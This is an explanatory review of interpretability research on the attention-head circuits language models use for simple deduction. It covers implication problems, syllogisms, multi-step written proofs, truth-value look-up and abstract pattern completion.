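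The problems in *A Implies B* consist of two rules, three facts and a question:

A or B implies C. D implies E. A is true. B is false. D is true. What is the truth value of C?

The prompt begins with several solved problems, so the model answers with a short proof in the same style, such as "A is true. A or B implies C. C is true." The researchers focused on the first letter of the proof. To write A, a model has to find the rule about C, identify A and B as the letters it depends on, and choose the true one, all before writing anything. On problems with "or", Gemma-2-9B wrote a correct proof about 83 percent of the time and Mistral-7B about 70 percent. Gemma-2-27B reached 86 percent on a version that also included "and".

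To find the heads involved, the researchers asked about E instead of C, which makes D the right first letter. They then patched activations from this altered prompt into the original run. The heads that shifted the model's preference from A to D fall into four families, listed here in the order in which they act:

| Family | Where it works | What it attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating heads | The C in the question | The C that ends the rule "A or B implies C" |
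| Mover heads | The colon at the end of the prompt | The C in the question |
| Fact-processing heads | The same colon | The sentence "A is true" |
| Decision heads | The same colon | The letter A |

In Gemma-2-9B, a rule-locating head in layer 19 puts more than 85 percent of its attention on the right conclusion. A mover head in layer 23 brings the result to the colon by putting about half of its attention on the question letter, whichever letter that is. A fact-processing head in layer 26 puts about 60 percent on the right fact, and a decision head in layer 30 puts about 80 percent on the right letter. These shares exclude attention to the solved examples. When the researchers swapped the two rules and patched only the keys, the largest effects came from keys that rule-locating heads use.

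They also tested whether the circuit's heads are sufficient by letting only those heads respond to the original question and freezing all others at their activations for the altered question. The table gives the model's preference for the correct letter as a share of the intact model's preference. A value of −1 means the model prefers the other letter as strongly as the intact model prefers the correct one.

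| Heads left free | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| All four families | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All but rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All but mover heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All but fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All but decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

The full circuit in Gemma-2-9B has only 13 heads, so 0.94 is impressive. Removing any one family of heads eliminates most of the preference for the right letter, but Gemma-2-9B keeps a slight preference without the fact-processing heads. This may be because the test compares A with D, and choosing between those two mostly requires finding the right rule. The facts matter more for choosing between A and B, which the test does not measure.

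The rule-locating heads work backwards from the conclusion in the question to the rule that ends with it, much as the deduction heads in the tree model start from a child and find its parent. An induction head at the C in the question would attend to whatever followed the earlier C, which is a period. The rule-locating heads differ in whether they attend to the letter or the period. One head in Mistral-7B puts 93 percent of its attention on the letter, so it does not behave like an induction head here. For the other rule-locating heads in that model, the researchers added up the attention to the letter and the period, so the two patterns can't be told apart.

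After writing the first fact, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B reuse their rule-locating and decision heads to write the rule. The two-layer model also repeats the same look-up as it writes a chain. Gemma-2-27B has the same four families of heads, plus heads that attend to the words "and" and "or". Its fact-processing heads often influence the output directly instead of through the decision heads.

### Waiting for the question

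*A Implies B* describes the reasoning of these models as "lazy", because they do little with the rules and facts until they reach the question. Waiting makes sense for a model trained on ordinary text, where most statements are never followed by a question that depends on them, so working out every consequence in advance would be wasted effort. A model trained only on these puzzles, however, is always asked about one of two rules or chains, so preparing both answers might help. The researchers did not test this explanation.

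Their main experiment could not have revealed earlier processing, because the original and altered prompts are identical up to the question. With a causal mask, the activations up to that point are identical too, so patching them changes nothing, even if the model has already processed the facts there. Swapping the truth values of A and B gives better evidence. In Mistral-7B, patching the keys of one group of fact-processing heads at the facts shifted the answer, while patching queries or values there had little effect. This suggests that later positions attend to the facts and that the model does not combine the facts where they appear.

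For comparison, the researchers trained small transformers on similar problems with longer chains. A model with three layers, three heads per layer and no MLPs solved all of them. At the question letter, its second layer writes a signal that depends on which chain the question is about. If the question is about the simple chain, which has no "and" or "or", the third layer puts over 90 percent of its attention on the question letter, where a simple classifier can already identify the first letter of the answer with more than 97 percent accuracy. If the question is about the other chain, the third layer attends to the rules and facts instead. Subtracting the average signal made the model answer a question about the simple chain with the first letter for the other chain.

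Like the pretrained models, the small model seems to work out only what the question requires, although the researchers conclude that it is not "lazy" in this sense. Their classifier read the answer at the question letter, when the model already had the question. When the question concerned the other chain, classifiers could not recover the simple chain's answer from any layer at or after that point. Their best accuracy was 32.7 percent, about the same as guessing among the three letters that start the chains. A better-supported difference is that the small model merges steps that the pretrained models carry out in separate heads. This may be partly because it has only nine heads, which leaves little room for specialized ones.

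### Syllogisms by elimination

A chain of two rules can also take the form of a syllogism:

All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are

Given "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", a model should predict C. An ordinary induction head instead predicts B, because B followed "All A are" earlier in the prompt. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) studied how GPT-2 Medium, a 345-million-parameter model, avoids this error. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave C a higher probability than B, which it did 67 percent of the time.

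The circuit they found corrects an early mistake:

1. Some heads continue the repeated phrase and promote B. Kim and colleagues call this long induction.
2. Induction heads at the second B attend to the token after the first B and so register that B occurs twice.
3. A head in layer 11, working at the position of C, attends to the second B and lowers the score of B.
4. Later heads carry this information and the letter C to the end of the prompt, where C overtakes B.

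To find the parts that depend on the link between the premises, Kim and colleagues replaced the second B with a new letter. They then used path patching, which changes only the connection between chosen components, to trace the layer-11 head back to four induction heads. Using the logit lens, they found that the layer-11 head lowers the score of whatever letter it attends to. When they replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with averages, the circuit performed as well as the full model. Averaging the outputs of the circuit's heads instead made performance fall.

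The result is quite different from the three-layer model of Guo and colleagues, which retrieves B and then uses it to search for the rule that begins with B. GPT-2 Medium eliminates B because it occurs twice, and C remains. This resembles how Guo and colleagues' model guessed among the ends before it learned to chain. A second chain would show whether elimination is enough:

All A are B. All K are L. All B are C. All L are M. Therefore, all A are

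Suppressing both B and L leaves C and M, with no basis for choosing between them. The syllogisms in the study contained only one chain each, but Llama-2's even split among the ends of several chains is at least consistent with such a mechanism.

The circuit survived changes in wording, such as numbers instead of letters or "each" instead of "all". It was also necessary and sufficient for the four forms of syllogism on which GPT-2 Medium scored at least 60 percent, all affirmative. On most forms with "no" or "not", the model did badly and the circuit was not sufficient.

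The findings held less well for syllogisms that used real words instead of letters. Kim and colleagues tested syllogisms with true premises ("All men are humans") and with false ones ("All people are blond"). The model needed the circuit in both cases. The circuit alone recovered much of the model's performance with true premises but not with false ones, so other heads must contribute. In another test, they replaced the subject of the syllogism, which should not affect the choice between B and C. The average preference for C stayed the same with letters but fell by 0.66 in logit difference with words, though the effect varied widely between examples.

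Kim and colleagues attribute this to knowledge from pretraining that contaminates the logical circuit. That is plausible, but false beliefs are not the only source of difficulty, because some models do worse with words than with letters even when the premises are true. Llama-3.2-1B got every syllogism with letters right, 81 percent of those with true premises and 70 percent of those with false ones. Pythia-410M got 99 percent right with letters, but did worse with true premises (40 percent) than with false ones (51 percent). Both models showed a suppression pattern like GPT-2 Medium's. Two small Qwen2.5 models also suppressed B, but at the end of the prompt rather than at the position of C.

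### Choosing premises and rules in written proofs

These experiments examined how models produce a single word. *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studies proofs with several written steps. The prompt contains 8 to 18 rules and facts, with one or two premises per rule, and worked examples that show how to write the proof. The model keeps a list of the statements it has established. At each step it chooses one or two of them, names a rule, writes the conclusion and adds it to the list. This is forward chaining in writing, so it is closer to what the two-layer model does than any of the tasks above.

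To find the difficult points, Nguyen and colleagues looked for tokens in correct proofs to which the models gave a probability below 0.8. Most involved deciding which premise to use, whether to add another, or which rule to apply. Choosing a premise is especially demanding because the statement must already be on the list, some rule must be able to use it, and it should come next in the search order used in the examples. Once a model has chosen its premises and rule, it usually gives the conclusion a high probability.

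Nguyen and colleagues altered the facts, rules or examples that determine each decision, then patched individual attention heads in four models with roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters. They distinguished heads that read information where it appears in the prompt, which were mostly in earlier layers, from heads that use it just before the decision. Among the second group, heads that match rule conditions to established statements tended to come first, followed by heads that implement the search order and heads that select a premise and a rule. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring a single head raised the probability of the correct rule by more than 30 percentage points.

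These labels describe what information a head responds to, not how the head finds it. Matching the premises of a rule against a list of statements could well involve induction heads, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test this. Many heads also had several roles. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the same three heads read facts, rule conditions and whole rules.

Nguyen and colleagues then set the most important heads for all three decisions to zero, about 3 percent of heads (at most 30 of 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B). Stepwise accuracy on the artificial problems fell almost to zero in all four models, from about 65 percent in Qwen3-8B and about 50 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered accuracy far less.

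The heads also mattered on ProntoQA and ProofWriter, two existing sets of logic problems in English with two and three possible answers, respectively. After the ablation, Phi-4 scored 44.6 percent on ProntoQA and 29.2 percent on ProofWriter, about what it would get by guessing. It still wrote in the format of a proof but no longer reasoned correctly, so the ablation had not simply destroyed its ability to produce text.

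### Whether the heads are specific to deduction

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the damaged models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Removing the heads for one decision at a time had about the same effect as removing random heads, but removing all three groups together did substantially more harm than removing the same number of random heads. The paper's introduction mentions only a slight decrease, which does not fit this result well.

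The loss on MMLU makes it hard to call these heads a circuit for deduction alone. Multiple-choice questions also require a model to compare options in the prompt, select one and copy its letter. Heads that retrieve information from the prompt would help with these steps as well as with logic. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models recruit deductive heads for broad knowledge tasks, but it is at least as likely that general-purpose heads take part in deduction.

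Setting heads to zero can also harm performance for reasons unrelated to the task. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, ablated groups of about five to ten heads in models trained to reason at length. Removing heads from circuits for trivia questions reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores on four mathematics and science tests to zero, including one on which it had scored 66.2 percent. In a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family, removing trivia heads changed no score by more than 10 percentage points, and two scores rose. A collapse after ablation can therefore mean that a small model needs those heads for almost every task.

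A better control than removing random heads would be to remove the deductive heads and test the model on a task that requires look-up but no logic, such as finding a name in a list and copying the number next to it. If this ruined performance on that task too, the deductive heads would be general look-up heads that deduction uses. That would make the comparison with small models more interesting, because induction heads are also general look-up heads.

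### Looking up truth values

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked beyond implication and used 11 kinds of logical rule, including De Morgan's laws, which relate "and" and "or" through negation. A typical problem sets A to true and B to false, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks for C. Harder problems require the model to work out an intermediate value first. The model has to answer immediately with "True" or "False".

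Chen and colleagues replaced the activations of the facts, the logical expression and the question with averages, one layer at a time. In Qwen3-8B, the facts mattered most in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. This order was the same when the expression came before the facts in the prompt instead of after them, so prompt order alone does not explain it. The same pattern held in Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

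This seems to conflict with *A Implies B*, where heads process the facts only after other heads have found the rule, but the two methods measure different things. Averaging the facts in a given layer shows whether the model still depends on the information stored at those positions, which it may do less once other positions have copied that information. Patching a head shows when that head affects the answer. Chen and colleagues also found that the truth values kept some influence in late layers, especially on two-step problems. This late influence was stronger for the kinds of rules on which the models made more errors, with an average correlation of 0.449.

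Chen and colleagues sorted attention heads into three groups by their attention patterns. Splitting heads attend to commas that separate parts of the problem. Transmission heads gather information from within a part at its last token. Fact-retrieval heads attend from the expression or the question back to the words "True" and "False", mostly in middle and late layers. Retrieving "True" for A after reading "A is True" has the same form as retrieving B after reading A>B, so an induction head could do it with a slightly longer reach. But a head can attend to truth values without matching the variable, and they did not test for induction heads.

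Ablation only partly confirmed these groups. In the Qwen3 models, removing any of the groups did much more harm than removing heads outside them, and removing fact-retrieval heads usually did the most. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effects of removing different groups were hard to tell apart, and in Mistral-7B, removing heads outside the groups was also very harmful.

The analysis included only pairs of prompts with opposite answers where the model got both right. This was about 75 percent of the pairs for the Qwen3 models, but only 35 to 40 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Guessing independently would give two right answers 25 percent of the time, so a good part of the data for these two models may be lucky guesses. Those guesses would be enough to blur the distinction between groups of heads.

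### Matching roles instead of letters

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes heads in Llama-3-70B that match by role. The prompt gives two examples of a pattern and the beginning of a third:

cat dog cat, sun pen sun, box key

The pattern is ABA, so the next word should be "box". If the pattern were ABB, it would be "key". Ordinary induction doesn't help because neither word has appeared before. The model solved 95 percent of such problems, which used randomly chosen words.

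The study identifies three stages. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the last word of each example with the words before it and record which role it repeats, A or B. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt attend to these last words and retrieve the role that should come next. Later, retrieval heads find the word with that role in the unfinished example. Patching experiments gave evidence for each stage, and removing the strongest heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right word to zero.

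The researchers then checked whether symbolic induction heads were ordinary induction heads. They measured each head's prefix matching on a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens. This correlated at only 0.13 with the head's effect on the pattern task, compared with 0.82 for a measure of function-vector heads. So in Llama-3-70B, the heads that continue abstract patterns are largely distinct from those that continue literal ones.

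The model has to infer the pattern from examples instead of applying a stated rule, so the task is not deduction, but it allows an unusually direct comparison between a pretrained model and models trained for a single task. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers with the dimensions of GPT-2 Small on the same two patterns, with one example per prompt. These models also developed symbol abstraction heads, but not symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, the last position held the two words of the unfinished example in separate parts of its vector, and the layers gradually rotated the vector, in a way that depended on the pattern, until the right word was in the part that determines the output.

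Llama-3-70B thus starts the task in a similar way to the small model but finishes it differently. The evidence for the rotation is weaker than for the heads, because it comes from projections of the residual stream and linear decoders instead of interventions. The prompts also differed slightly, since Llama-3-70B saw two examples. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a pretrained model contains a small model's whole circuit just because it contains part of it.

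Li and Webb also asked what makes a model represent roles. They swapped the average representations of roles A and B and counted how often the answer changed to fit the other pattern. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the answer never changed when the model had just reached 95 percent accuracy. With 100 tokens it changed 5 percent of the time, and with 500 or more it almost always changed. Adding patterns had a similar effect, and at 100 tokens, going from two patterns to ten raised the figure from 5 to 95 percent. Models with small vocabularies caught up if training continued long enough.

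Architecture mattered much less. Networks without any attention showed the same effect, so a representation of roles is not enough to show that a model has a particular kind of head. Small logic models have vocabularies of a few dozen tokens, far fewer than pretrained models. Training the two-layer model with hundreds of letters might therefore make it a better guide to large models, though it already has to use the rules in the prompt to write out a chain.

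### How the circuits compare

Each circuit includes some kind of look-up, but the studies differ in what the heads match and in how closely researchers examined them.

| Study | Likely look-up by matching | Other operations | Test for induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Implies B* | From the question letter to the rule that ends with it | Moving the result, choosing a fact and a letter | None |
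| Kim and colleagues | From the second B to the token after the first | Suppressing B, copying C | Attention patterns and path patching on the syllogisms |
| Nguyen and colleagues | From established statements to rule conditions | Following a search order, deciding when to stop | None |
| Chen and colleagues | From variables to truth values | Marking boundaries, collecting information | None |
| *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* | From a role to the word that has it | Converting words to roles | Prefix matching on random tokens |

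Only Kim and colleagues found induction heads involved in a deductive task. Some of these heads help suppress the middle term, while others wrongly promote it as the answer. In the two-layer model, by contrast, looking up what follows A is always correct because the model writes every step. A pretrained model that skips the intermediate step has to prevent the same look-up from deciding its answer.

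None of the studies shows a head using the tail of one rule to find the next within a single forward pass, as the third layer does in Guo and colleagues' model. The problems in *A Implies B* need only one rule. The circuit for syllogisms appears to avoid the second look-up. Chen and colleagues traced stages of processing on their two-step problems instead of individual links between rules. Nguyen and colleagues' models do chain rules, but they write out the steps, so each established statement is available as text for the next step.

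The weights of these models are public, so further tests would be fairly easy. Researchers could run the standard test with repeated random tokens on the rule-locating heads of Gemma-2-9B and the rule-selecting heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Heads that pass are general induction heads, and heads that attend to the previous copy of the current token are closer to deduction heads. Patching only the heads' keys, with one rule's letters exchanged for another's, would then show whether the heads find the rule by its letters or by its position in the list.

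### The limits of scaling up

All of these models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and most of them made many mistakes even on these very simple tasks. A stronger model might use the same circuit more reliably or solve the problems in another way. We can't tell which from the existing studies, because they mostly analyze cases in which the model was right.

Larger models are also harder to analyze. *A Implies B* examined Gemma-2-27B less thoroughly than the smaller models for lack of computing power. In larger versions of GPT-2, Kim and colleagues found that the contributions of individual heads became more complex. The role of MLPs is also only partly understood. They mattered little in *A Implies B*, but Chen and colleagues could show when MLPs affected the answer but not what they computed, and Nguyen and colleagues left them out.

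Training after pretraining can change the circuits again. Park and colleagues compared models before and after training on long written solutions and found many newly active heads, most of which persisted. Reinforcement learning activated fewer heads, and the set kept changing during training. But GPT-2 Medium's syllogism circuit looked nearly the same after Betz and colleagues fine-tuned the model on texts about critical thinking. Researchers therefore have to check whether a circuit found in a pretrained model survives in a reasoning model derived from it.

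Even the circuits researchers have found are incomplete. The circuit in Mistral-7B starts at layer 9, and *A Implies B* does not explain how earlier layers prepare the letters, rules and facts that the circuit uses. The paper describes checking whether a reasoning circuit is sufficient as a major open problem, partly because it is unclear whether this preparation belongs to the circuit.
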